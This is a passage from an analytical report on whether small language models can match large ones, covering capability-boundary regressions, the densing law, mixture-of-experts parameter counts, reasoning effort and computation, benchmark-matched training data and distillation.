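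That second comparison probably exaggerates the saving. NVIDIA made Minitron by pruning a larger model (removing parts of it) and then retraining it on the larger model's outputs. The reported computation is only enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens, so it evidently covers the retraining but not the training of the larger model.

The study also relies on outside estimates of the computation used to train large proprietary models such as GPT-4.5, although excluding those models left the main results intact. It leaves out reasoning models, which now lead every index discussed here. Training computation depends on both parameters and tokens, so its coefficient can't be used to isolate the effect of parameters. For example, a 27B model uses the same computation as a 270B model if it is trained on ten times as much text as the larger model.

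### The best score attainable at each size

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the top scores of models of a given size, rather than the average score that an ordinary regression estimates. They combined about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard with 2,400 that they tested themselves, including releases up to March 2026. They used six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition mathematics problems.

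For each benchmark, they estimated a "capability boundary", the 98th percentile of post-trained models' scores at each level of pre-training computation. Only about 2% of models at a given level should score above it. They fitted the boundary as an S-shaped curve, using a loss that weights a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so the curve lies near the top of the data instead of in the middle.

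They chose a percentile over the maximum because the maximum tends to rise with the number of models tested and can be determined by one suspicious model. For example, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 8%.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the boundary lasts by fitting it to models from one period and testing it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the expected 98%. On MATH Level 5, more of the new models exceeded it, so the boundary was moving.

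#### A boundary that depends on size and date

Their size–time model replaces computation with the number of parameters:

log-odds of the boundary = α + βx + φ(t) + δg + θxg

Here x is the logarithm of the parameter count, φ(t) is a smooth time trend, and g is 0 in the early period and 1 in the late one. The effect of size is β early on and β + θ later, so it can grow or shrink over time. The time trend serves the same purpose as c in the simpler equation, and this equation has no developer terms.

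| Benchmark | 13B boundary, earliest date | 13B boundary, latest date | Late effect of size (β + θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

By the end of the data, the best 13B models could solve nearly all the mathematics problems but answer only about half the MMLU-Pro questions, which depend more on knowledge. The late effect of size is larger for mathematics on the log-odds scale, but mathematics scores have little room left to improve. If x is a natural logarithm, going from 13 to 130 billion parameters raises the boundary from 94% to 99% on MATH Level 5 and from 52% to 76% on MMLU-Pro. If x is a base-10 logarithm, the boundary rises to 97% on MATH Level 5 and 63% on MMLU-Pro. In both cases, the two sizes look almost equal on the mathematics test but not on MMLU-Pro.

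Post-training helps explain the difference. Models with only pre-training were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5. Post-training can therefore improve a small model's mathematics a lot, but its MMLU-Pro score much less.

These results are observational, as Zhang and colleagues stress. The best 13B models of 2026 may have trained on much more text than those of 2023, so the rise to 94% doesn't show that parameters became unimportant. In a separate analysis by pre-training computation, they found that the boundary on MATH Level 5 rose mainly for high-computation models, with little sign of improvement for low-computation ones. A model with few parameters can still be in the high-computation group if its developer trained it on enough tokens.

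The age of the benchmarks matters too. On the leaderboard's first version, extra computation made little or no difference to the late-period boundary on any benchmark except MMLU. Most of the tests had probably become too easy or leaked into training data, so these results alone don't show that scale had stopped mattering.

#### How a boundary differs from an average

The boundary is the right measure of what a developer could achieve at a given size with the best current methods, while the average better predicts how a typical model of that size will score. If a few developers find a much better way to post-train 13B models and everyone else carries on as before, the boundary rises but the average barely changes.

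The claim that small models can match large ones is about the upper boundary of scores at each size, while the claim that they do match is closer to one about averages. Estimating a boundary takes far more data than estimating an average. With 20 models in a class, the 98th percentile is practically the best model's score, so comparing it across classes has the same problems as comparing the best models. Zhang and colleagues could estimate the boundary only because they had thousands of models, most of them other people's fine-tuned versions of a few dozen base models.

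### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured progress by asking how large an older kind of model would have to be to match a new one. They define capability density as:

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size a reference model would need to get the same score. MiniCPM-3-4B, for example, has a density of about 3, so it performs like a reference model with roughly 12 billion parameters.

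Xiao and colleagues calculated a model's effective size in three steps. First, they trained reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a scaling law that predicts loss on the benchmark answers from parameters and training tokens. Next, they used a series of stronger models to fit an S-shaped curve that predicts benchmark scores from that loss. Finally, they used the curve to convert a new model's score into a loss, and the scaling law to calculate how many parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to reach that loss.

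They did this for 29 open-weight models that had been through pre-training only, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They then fitted a line to the highest densities over time:

ln(maximum density) = A × t + B

With t in days, A was about 0.0073, which gives a doubling time of ln(2)/A, or about 95 days. A later version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's summary, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

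Other data support a similar pace. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) analyzed more than 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Among those with an average score above 35%, the 25th percentile of size fell about tenfold in a year, equivalent to halving every 3.6 months. The April fit above implies a much shorter halving time of b × log₁₀(2)/c, about one month, but it is based on ten models and includes gains from post-training.

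#### Objections

One objection is that density treats extra training text as if it were extra parameters. The reference models are always trained on 1 trillion tokens, while Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion. With the 2022 Chinchilla constants, an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same predicted loss as a 53B model trained on 1 trillion, so its density would be 6.6 without any improvement in method. With the revised constants, it would be 2.9. Xiao and colleagues agree that larger and better training datasets explain much of the growth in density. Density is still useful for judging how much a model of a given size can do, but it is a poor measure of improvements in method.

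The law also relies on extrapolation, since the largest reference model has 0.8 billion parameters and the effective sizes reach billions of parameters. Because the law follows the highest density at each date, a growing number of small models could raise the line even if the typical model's density stayed the same. Puri's use of the 25th percentile makes this less likely to explain the whole trend.

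Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers optimise for the benchmarks or include similar material in pre-training, which raises the measured density. They tested only pre-trained models to limit this, and proposed using newly written tests in future. The choice of benchmark also matters, because *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no comparable growth on factual recall.

#### Why the law doesn't imply equality within a vintage

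The densing law compares the best models from different dates. It implies that a model released 3.5 months from now could match one of today's best with half as many parameters. It does not imply that a smaller model can match a larger one released on the same day. According to Tsinghua University's summary, the hypothesis behind the law is that fully trained models of different sizes made by the same process have equal density. If that is right, the larger of two such models has the larger effective size and should score higher.

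The August 2026 tie shows how little the law explains over a short period. GLM-5.2 has 28 times as many total parameters as Qwen3.8 27B, but Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B only 59 days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. At one doubling every 3.5 months, density would grow by a factor of about 1.5 in that time, and a 28-fold increase would take about 17 months.

The answer changes if size is measured in active parameters. GLM-5.2 has only about 1.5 times as many active parameters as Qwen3.8 27B, so two months of progress at the rate the law predicts would be enough to explain the tie.

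## Architecture and reasoning effort

The August tie between Qwen3.8 27B and GLM-5.2 looks more or less remarkable depending on whether size means total or active parameters. Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs and, roughly, how many facts it can store. Active parameters determine how much arithmetic it does per token. The total arithmetic for an answer also depends on the answer's length, including any reasoning, so a small model that reasons for longer can do as much arithmetic as a large one.

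### Memory, arithmetic and stored facts

A server has to keep all of a model's parameters available, because the router may select any expert for the next token. At the common precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes. Qwen3.5-27B therefore needs 54 GB for its weights, and Artificial Analysis noted that it fits on one Nvidia H100 processor, which has 80 GB of memory. Qwen3.5-397B needs 794 GB, or ten such processors for the weights alone. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) explains that adding experts increases memory use but requires almost no extra computation.

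Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, according to *Inference economics of language models* (2025). The dense 27B model therefore needs about 54 billion operations per token. That is about 60% more than the 397B model, which has 17 billion active parameters and needs about 34 billion.

Active parameter counts are less standardised than total counts. Raschka advises checking whether a published figure includes shared experts, dense layers, embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and the output layer.

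A model that does less arithmetic per token isn't always faster. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared the dense Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with about 3 billion active parameters. Including working space, the MoE model used 70 GB of memory, compared with 17 GB for the dense model. It generated 4,618 tokens a second, compared with the dense model's 12,767. On 256 school mathematics problems, their scores differed by only three.

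One reason is that generating text often depends more on how fast the processor can read parameters from memory than on arithmetic. A dense model reads each parameter once for a whole batch of users. In an MoE model, different users' tokens go to different experts. If the router selects 1/s of the experts for each token, a batch of b tokens uses on average this share of them:

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token, or 1 in 32. A batch of 32 tokens uses about 163 experts, and a batch of 100 uses about 245. A busy server processing 100 tokens at once therefore reads nearly the whole model at every step, while each expert handles only about three tokens. Epoch AI's rough rule is that an MoE model using an eighth of its experts costs about as much to run as a dense model half its total size.

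For factual recall, total parameters matter more than active parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that total parameters alone explained 67% of the variation in recall across 41 MoE models, while active parameters alone explained 41%. A tenfold increase in total parameters raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points, almost the same as for 52 dense models. A 397B MoE model therefore behaves much like a 397B dense one for recall.

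The relationship is loose, however. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) used dense models to calibrate a different test, based on memorised text, and then estimated minimum sizes for 16 MoE models. The estimates reached 86% of the true total size for some models, but that percentage varied too widely for a constant multiplier to convert the estimates into true sizes.

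### What MoE training experiments show

Researchers separate the effects of total and active parameters by training sets of models with different combinations of the two. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that adding total parameters lowered pre-training loss more effectively than adding arithmetic per token. As the training budget grew, the best design had more total parameters and fewer active ones. Arithmetic per token appeared to matter more when the trained model was solving problems.

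*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) extends the Chinchilla formula to MoE models. In the notation used earlier, with N as total parameters:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + C/(1 − S)^c + J/((1 − S)^d × N^g)

S measures sparsity and is zero for a dense model. The last two terms grow with S, so a sparser model has a higher loss at a fixed total size and amount of training text. But it also takes less compute to train, and the compute saved can be used to add parameters. With parameters added this way, greater sparsity lowered the best achievable loss at every training budget in the study.

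Whether an MoE model can match a dense model with the same total parameters depends on what else the experimenter holds equal. In a small test in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), an MoE model with 85 million parameters beat a dense model that did the same amount of arithmetic per token, but lost to a dense model with the same total parameters. The loss is unsurprising, because the larger dense model did 93 times as much arithmetic in the layers that differed. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) instead holds both total parameters and training computation equal. An MoE model does less computation per token, so it can train on more text with the same total computation, and a well-designed one can then outperform the dense model.

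*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), which drew on more than 280 training runs, also found that a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can reach the same loss as a dense one with the same training budget and less memory. Its largest models had 5 billion total parameters, far fewer than the models on leaderboards have. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that MoE models overfit more than dense ones when trained repeatedly on the same data, so the extra training text they need also has to be new.

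*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports the most useful result for comparing leaderboard models. Performance on memorisation tasks improved with more total parameters, even when most were inactive. Reasoning performance depended more on active computation and peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter. Models that used more experts per token did better on reasoning tasks even when their pre-training loss was the same. This is an exception to the finding, mentioned earlier, that models with equal loss on the same data have equal capabilities.

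This may also explain why a dense 27B model can compete on coding and mathematics but fall behind on facts. The 27B model has more active parameters than Qwen3.5-397B but less than a tenth as many total parameters in which to store facts.

### The geometric-mean rule

People who run models at home often use the rule of thumb that an MoE model performs like a dense model whose size is the geometric mean of the MoE model's total and active parameters, √(total × active). The Qwen3.5 family fits this rule well.

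| Model | Total | Active | Geometric mean | Index v4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35B | 3B | 10B | 37 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 27B | 27B | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122B | 10B | 35B | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397B | 17B | 82B | 45 |

Ranking the models by total parameters puts the 35B above the higher-scoring 27B, and ranking them by active parameters puts the 27B above the higher-scoring 397B. Of the three measures, only the geometric mean of total and active parameters never ranks a lower-scoring model above a higher-scoring one. A line fitted to the scores against the logarithm of this mean rises about 9 points per tenfold increase and passes within a point of all four scores, but four models from one developer are very little evidence.

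The rule has little theoretical support. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a variant that counts shared parameters in full and multiplies expert parameters by √(k/E), where the router selects k of E experts. For a model made only of experts, this equals the geometric mean of the active and total parameter counts. The justification is an intuition that effective capacity lies between those two counts, which would support many other formulas equally well.

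Estimates from older training runs fit the rule less well. *The qs Inequality* (Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, 2026) estimated how many times larger a dense model would have to be than an MoE model's active size to match its quality. DeepSpeed-MoE had a loss of 2.12, compared with 2.34 for a dense model of the same active size, and the paper used an early scaling law to convert this gap into a multiplier of 3.7. A smaller pair of models gave 5.3. The table compares the paper's estimates with the √(E/k) that the rule implies.

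| Model | Experts selected | Multiplier implied by the rule | Estimated multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM | 2 of 64 | 5.7 | 4–6 |
| ST-MoE | 2 of 64 | 5.7 | about 3 |
| GShard | 2 of 128 | 8 | 5–6 |
| DeepSpeed-MoE | 1 of 128 | 11 | 4–5 |
| Switch-C | 1 of 2,048 | 45 | about 3 |

The rule's figures are somewhat too high here because they treat the whole model as experts, but that can't explain Switch-C, where the rule is off by a factor of 15. The estimates are also sensitive to small errors in the losses. The conversion raises the ratio of losses to the 13th power, so a 1% error in either loss changes the multiplier by about 14%. Designs have also improved since these models came out. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that an MoE model with 0.85 billion active parameters performed about as well as a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, a multiplier of seven.

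I would use the rule only for a rough idea of overall scores, and only for models that aren't extremely sparse. It is the wrong measure for memory and facts, which depend on total parameters, and for arithmetic, which depends on active parameters. For GLM-5.2, the rule gives 174 billion parameters, 6.4 times the size of Qwen3.8 27B. At the densing law's rate, closing that gap would take about nine months, compared with 17 months if the gap is measured by total parameters and two months if it is measured by active parameters.

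### How a small model buys score with longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Each extra token requires another pass through the network, and later steps can build on or correct earlier ones. Many models offer several levels of reasoning effort. The table combines Artificial Analysis's figures for Qwen3.8 27B, read on 4 December 2026, with costs from its comparison *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*, read on 30 November, and the older scores from its comparison *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*.

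| Effort | Index v5.0.2 | Index v4.1.1 | Output tokens, v5.0.2 | Minutes per task, v5.0.2 | Cost per task, v5.0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 10 | 35 | 37.5M | 15.0 | $4.63 |
| Low | 16 | 43 | 77.3M | 19.3 | $1.91 |
| Medium | 18 | 44 | 89.3M | 23.1 | $2.51 |
| Xhigh | 20 | 52 | 128M | 27.9 | $3.53 |

On v5.0.2, the highest reasoning effort doubles the score and uses 3.4 times as many output tokens. Most of the gain comes from turning reasoning on. Going from medium to xhigh adds 2 points and uses 43% more tokens.

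On v4.1.1, the same step from medium to the highest effort added 8 points to Qwen3.8 27B's score, so the August tie existed only at the highest setting. At medium effort, the model would have been 9 points behind GLM-5.2 instead of one.

The model costs the most to run with reasoning off. Alibaba charges the same price per token at every level, and the model generates the fewest output tokens without reasoning, so the extra cost almost certainly comes from input. In agent tasks, the software resends the conversation at every step, so a model that plans badly may need more steps and therefore more input. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports that Qwen3.8 Max took 64 steps per task on an office-work test, compared with 14 for its predecessor, and its input grew 15-fold.

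### Comparing computation

Neither token counts nor parameter counts alone show how much work a model did. A simple estimate combines them:

operations = 2 × active parameters × output tokens

Artificial Analysis has a similar measure called Compute Proxy. The table applies the formula to Artificial Analysis's April 2026 token counts for running all of index v4.0.

| Model | Reasoning | Active parameters | Output tokens | Operations (× 10^18) | Index v4.0 |
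|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | on | 27B | 98M | 5.3 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | off | 27B | 25M | 1.4 | 37 |
| Gemma 4 31B | on | 31B | 39M | 2.4 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | off | 31B | 7.1M | 0.44 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | on | 3B | 100M | 0.60 | 37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | on | 4B | 73M | 0.58 | 31 |

Qwen3.5-27B scored 3 points higher than Gemma 4 31B but used more than twice as many operations. Qwen3.5-35B with reasoning tied with Qwen3.5-27B without reasoning, using less than half the operations. Having few active parameters can therefore be an advantage when the amount of computation is fixed, because each reasoning token takes few operations.

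The formula leaves out input tokens, which make up most of the tokens in agent tasks. On v5.0.2, Qwen3.8 27B processed 9.87 billion input tokens and generated 128 million. Servers can reuse stored results for text they have already processed, but even if they did so for 95% of the input, the rest would be almost four times the output. The April comparison may also leave out a lot of input, since v4.0 included agent tasks.

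The formula leaves out attention as well, the part of the network that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, wrote a fuller cost formula. For one answer of length L to a short prompt, it reduces to roughly:

cost = 2PL + (r + I) × D × L²

P is the number of active parameters, and D is the size per token of the key–value cache, the data that the model stores so that later tokens can refer back to it. The constant r depends on the attention design, and I converts memory reads into equivalent arithmetic. The first term is the simple formula, and the second grows with the square of the length. Sadhukhan and colleagues estimated that the second term was 10 to 1,000 times as large as the first for answers longer than about 4,000 tokens.

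Small models lose some of their advantage because their caches are large for their size. Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens, almost three times the size of its weights, while Qwen3-32B needs only 8 GB. An MoE design doesn't help, since it reduces P but not D. Newer attention designs do help, and Raschka lists several current models that use them, including Tencent Hy4 and Qwen3.6-35B. The 2025 multiples are probably too high for those models.

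The simple formula can also fail for unusual architectures. A looped transformer, for example, passes each token through the same layers several times, so it does more arithmetic than its parameter count implies. In November 2026, Thinking Machines released an open-weight looped transformer, Inkling 2 Mini, which scored 20 on the Intelligence Index.

### When reasoning can replace parameters

In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared using computation for a larger model with using it for more attempts by a smaller one. On many tasks, the smaller model with more attempts beat the larger model with a single attempt, according to the summary in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026).

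*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters beat GPT-4o on competition mathematics when the search strategy was tuned to the model and the problem. The study also compared total computation, counting both pre-training and answering. This comparison favours small models when the test is short, because a large model's training computation would normally be spread over years of use. Mathematics also favours small models that use search, because it is easier to recognise a correct solution than to find one.

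Sadhukhan and colleagues reached a conclusion less favourable to smaller models when they counted memory as well as computation. They tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics and coding to find the most accurate model for a given budget. The 14B model beat the 4B and 8B models even at low accuracy levels, and only the 14B and 32B models benefited from reasoning for more than 10,000 tokens. Below about 14 billion parameters, it was better to use extra computation on a larger model. In a second family of models, the threshold was 7 billion. A 27B model is above both thresholds, which may be part of why models of this size do well on reasoning-heavy indices.

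More reasoning doesn't always help. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) generated 30 billion tokens with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters. The best achievable score rose with compute, but no strategy was best for every model and difficulty level. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructed tasks, some with distracting details, on which longer reasoning can lower accuracy. On one of these tasks, two 32B models improved with longer reasoning while the much larger DeepSeek R1 gave erratic results, so large models may sometimes be easier to distract.

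The limits of extra reasoning are clearest on factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models at several effort levels and found no reliable benefit from more effort. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a similar limit for two related models from Thinking Machines. They used nearly the same number of tokens per task (25,000 and 24,000), but Inkling, with about a trillion parameters, answered 40% of factual questions correctly, while Inkling Small, with 276 billion, answered 31%.

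### Comparing models three ways

A fair comparison of a small model with a large one should report results with both at equal effort, both at equal computation, and each at its best. These three comparisons can give different results even for models close in size, such as Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B.

At the same effort label, Qwen3.5-27B leads Gemma by 3 points with reasoning and by 5 without. But effort labels are not standardised, and Qwen generated 2.5 times as many tokens as Gemma with reasoning on, so token counts are worth reporting alongside the scores.

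The lead disappears when the models use equal computation. Gemma scored 39 with 2.4 × 10^18 operations, while Qwen scored 37 with 1.4 × 10^18 and 42 with 5.3 × 10^18. Interpolating between Qwen's two results on a logarithmic scale gives it a score of about 39 at Gemma's number of operations. This is only an estimate. A proper test would run both models at several effort levels and compare their curves of score against operations, including input tokens and attention in the operation counts where possible.

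Qwen leads by 42 to 39 when each model is at its best setting. This comparison is the relevant one for someone with plenty of time and computing power, and headlines usually report it.

Giving models the same limit on output length is a poor way to equalize computation. If a model reaches the limit while still reasoning, it may never give an answer. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a 27B model under a tight limit scored 95.5% without reasoning and 18.4% with it. *The Coupling Tax* argues that such limits hurt larger models more because larger models reason for longer. Part of its evidence is that a 9B model typically reasoned for almost twice as long as an 8B model, but these models are so close in size that the difference must come more from training than from size.

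A comparison should run both models at the same numerical precision, or at least state the precision of each. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists Inkling in 16-bit and 4-bit versions. Lower precision can change a model's answers and their length, as it did for the forum user's 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8 27B. At 4 bits, Qwen3.5-397B still needs about 200 GB, nearly four times as much as the 27B at 16 bits.

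Evaluators should also record which company serves the model. Ten providers offer Qwen3.8 27B, and they can run it at different precisions and with different limits on output and context length. Doubleword, for example, serves it at 8-bit precision. Anyone whose score differs from a published one should check the provider, precision and limits before concluding that the model is better or worse than its developer claimed.

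## Training data, distillation and preparation for the tests

Z.ai's GLM-5 models are the clearest evidence that a model's score can rise a lot without the model getting larger. GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher than GLM-5.1 on v4.1 of the Intelligence Index, with the same 744 billion total and 40 billion active parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Two months later, GLM-5.3 gained another 7 points on v4.1.1 and reached 60, level with Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis lists at 2.8 trillion parameters. The table compares these gains with the gaps between models of different sizes.

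| Comparison | Ratio of total parameters | Difference in score | Index version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2 | 1 | 11 | v4.1 |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 1 | 7 | v4.1.1 |
| GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 | 2.1 | 8 | v4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-397B | 15 | 3 | v4.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B to GLM-5.3 | 28 | 8 | v4.1.1 |

Points are not exactly comparable between versions, but Z.ai raised the score by roughly 18 points in four months without adding parameters. That is more than twice the 8-point gap between the best small and best large models in August.

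Even GLM-5's 8-point gain over GLM-4.7 probably came more from other changes than from its larger size. Artificial Analysis reported that Z.ai also adopted a new architecture and increased the pre-training text from 23 to 28.5 trillion tokens. Based on the earlier regression on ten models, the extra parameters would account for about 2.5 of the 8 points, or 4.5 at the top of the 95% interval.

The 11-point gain came from more than post-training. According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.2 has a context window of a million tokens, five times that of GLM-5.1, and during mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, Z.ai introduced an attention design that needs less compute. GLM-5.2 also generated 43,000 tokens per index task, up from 26,000, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

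The effect of post-training is easier to isolate in GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai writes in GLM-5.3's model card that "every gain comes from post-training". Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the improvement. On Z.ai's private coding benchmark, GLM-5.2 completed 23.4% of the tasks using 96,000 tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 completed 31.4% using about 50,000 at its middle effort level.

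GLM-5.2 improved on GLM-5.1 by 16 points on both CritPt and Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 12 on Humanity's Last Exam, but its accuracy on the factual questions of AA-Omniscience rose only from 24.2% to 25.1%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports 34% for GLM-5.3 on the same measure. This increase may not mean that post-training improved recall, because GLM-5.2 attempted only 47% of the questions, and a version that declined fewer could score higher without storing any more facts.

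### The same effect in small models

Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved just as sharply. The table uses scores from *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3 4B-2507 is the July 2025 update of Qwen3 4B, and the two VL models are later versions that also accept images. GPQA and SuperGPQA consist of graduate-level questions. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and the AIME scores are for the versions with reasoning.

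| Test | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B-2507 | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 58.0 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 67.1 | 71.6 |
| GPQA | 41.7 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 55.9 | 61.9 |
| SuperGPQA | 32.0 | 35.8 | 42.8 | 40.3 | 44.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 65.6 | 67.3 | 81.3 | 74.5 | 80.3 |

The updated 4B beat the original 8B on all four tests, by 6 to 23 points. Among the VL models, where Alibaba gave both sizes the newer treatment, the 8B led on every test by 4 to 6 points. The first comparison therefore doesn't show that 4 billion parameters are as good as 8 billion.

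### Training on far more text

Developers train small models on many more tokens per parameter than the roughly 20 that minimise loss for a fixed amount of training computation. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the figures for Google's Gemma 3 family. The table's last column shows estimated pre-training computation, calculated as 6 × active parameters × tokens.

| Model | Total / active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Operations (× 10^24) |
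|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1B | 2T | 2,000 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B | 4T | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12B | 12T | 1,000 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 14T | 520 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284B / 13B | 32T | 113 | 2.5 |
| GLM-5 | 744B / 40B | 28.5T | 38 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6T / 49B | 33T | 21 | 9.7 |

A model that needs relatively little storage can still take a lot of computation to train. Gemma 3 27B took almost as much computation to pre-train as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has ten times as many parameters.

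With enough extra training text, a small model can catch up with an older large one. By the Chinchilla formula, increasing the text for a 27B model from 20 tokens per parameter to Gemma's 520 lowers the loss by 0.113 with the 2022 constants and 0.074 with the revised ones. Ten times as many parameters would lower it by about 0.064. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of pre-training computation.

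Overtraining a small model helps it much less against a large model released at the same time, because developers now train large models on just as much text. All three large models in the table were trained on at least twice as many tokens as Gemma 3 27B.

### Choosing and rewriting the text

The training text can also be better suited to the tests. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers ranked documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trained a simple classifier to recognise the top 10%, and used it to filter the full collection down to a tenth of its tokens. This can raise the score even if none of the kept documents contains a test question.

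Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that StableLM 2's developer rewrote some of its pre-training data to resemble question answering, and that the developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP Neo added instructions and answers to their pre-training data. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing candidate mixtures on benchmarks.

It is hard to tell how much of a dataset's apparent quality comes from its resemblance to the tests. The best dataset in one public competition for pre-training data came from a filter that used a popular post-training dataset as its example of good text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that such datasets may do well largely because they contain more material that resembles the tests. If so, a small model trained on "better" data scores higher partly because it has had more practice for the tests.

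### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Ordinary pre-training rewards the student only for the token that actually came next. A teacher supplies a probability for every possible token. If the text reads "she put the kettle on the", followed by "stove", the teacher might give 60% to "stove", 20% to "hob" and almost nothing to "cloud", and the student learns from all of these at once. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the quantity that training minimises:

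loss = −Σ P_T(x) × log P_S(x)

P_T and P_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token x, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, so Google reduced the work by sampling 256 tokens at each position according to the teacher's probabilities and ignoring the rest.

According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba used two-step distillation to post-train five dense models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and the 30B MoE model. These student models first trained on a teacher model's answers. They then generated their own answers, and training moved their token probabilities towards those of the teacher, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B. The second step corrects the student's own mistakes, which may never occur in the teacher's answers.

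Qwen3-32B, the dense Qwen3 model closest in size to Qwen3.8 27B, was a teacher in distillation rather than a student, so the Qwen3 report doesn't settle how Alibaba made the 27B. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the 27B as distilled from the larger model in its family.

#### How much a teacher can add

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how distillation affects pre-training loss. They varied the size and training text of both students and teachers, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. Teachers with the same loss were equally useful, whatever their size or training.

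Past a certain point, improving the teacher made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. In some other cases the student had a lower loss than its teacher.

With enough text and computation, ordinary training reached a loss at least as low as distillation did. Distillation needed less computation to reach the same loss, but only up to a limit that rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. For a developer who needs one small model and has no teacher, ordinary training is the better use of money.

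These experiments suggest that distillation reduces the text and computation needed for training but doesn't remove the limit that a small model's size places on its loss. They used one collection of English web text, models much smaller than those on leaderboards, and no post-training. They provide little evidence about students that copy a teacher's worked solutions to hard problems, which may be where distillation helps most. The title of *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) indicates that distillation at that stage affects the two abilities differently.

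#### What a tie with the teacher means

If a small model learned from a large one and scores nearly as well, users can run the small model instead. But the developer still needed the large model to train the small one, which might otherwise have scored lower or cost more to train.

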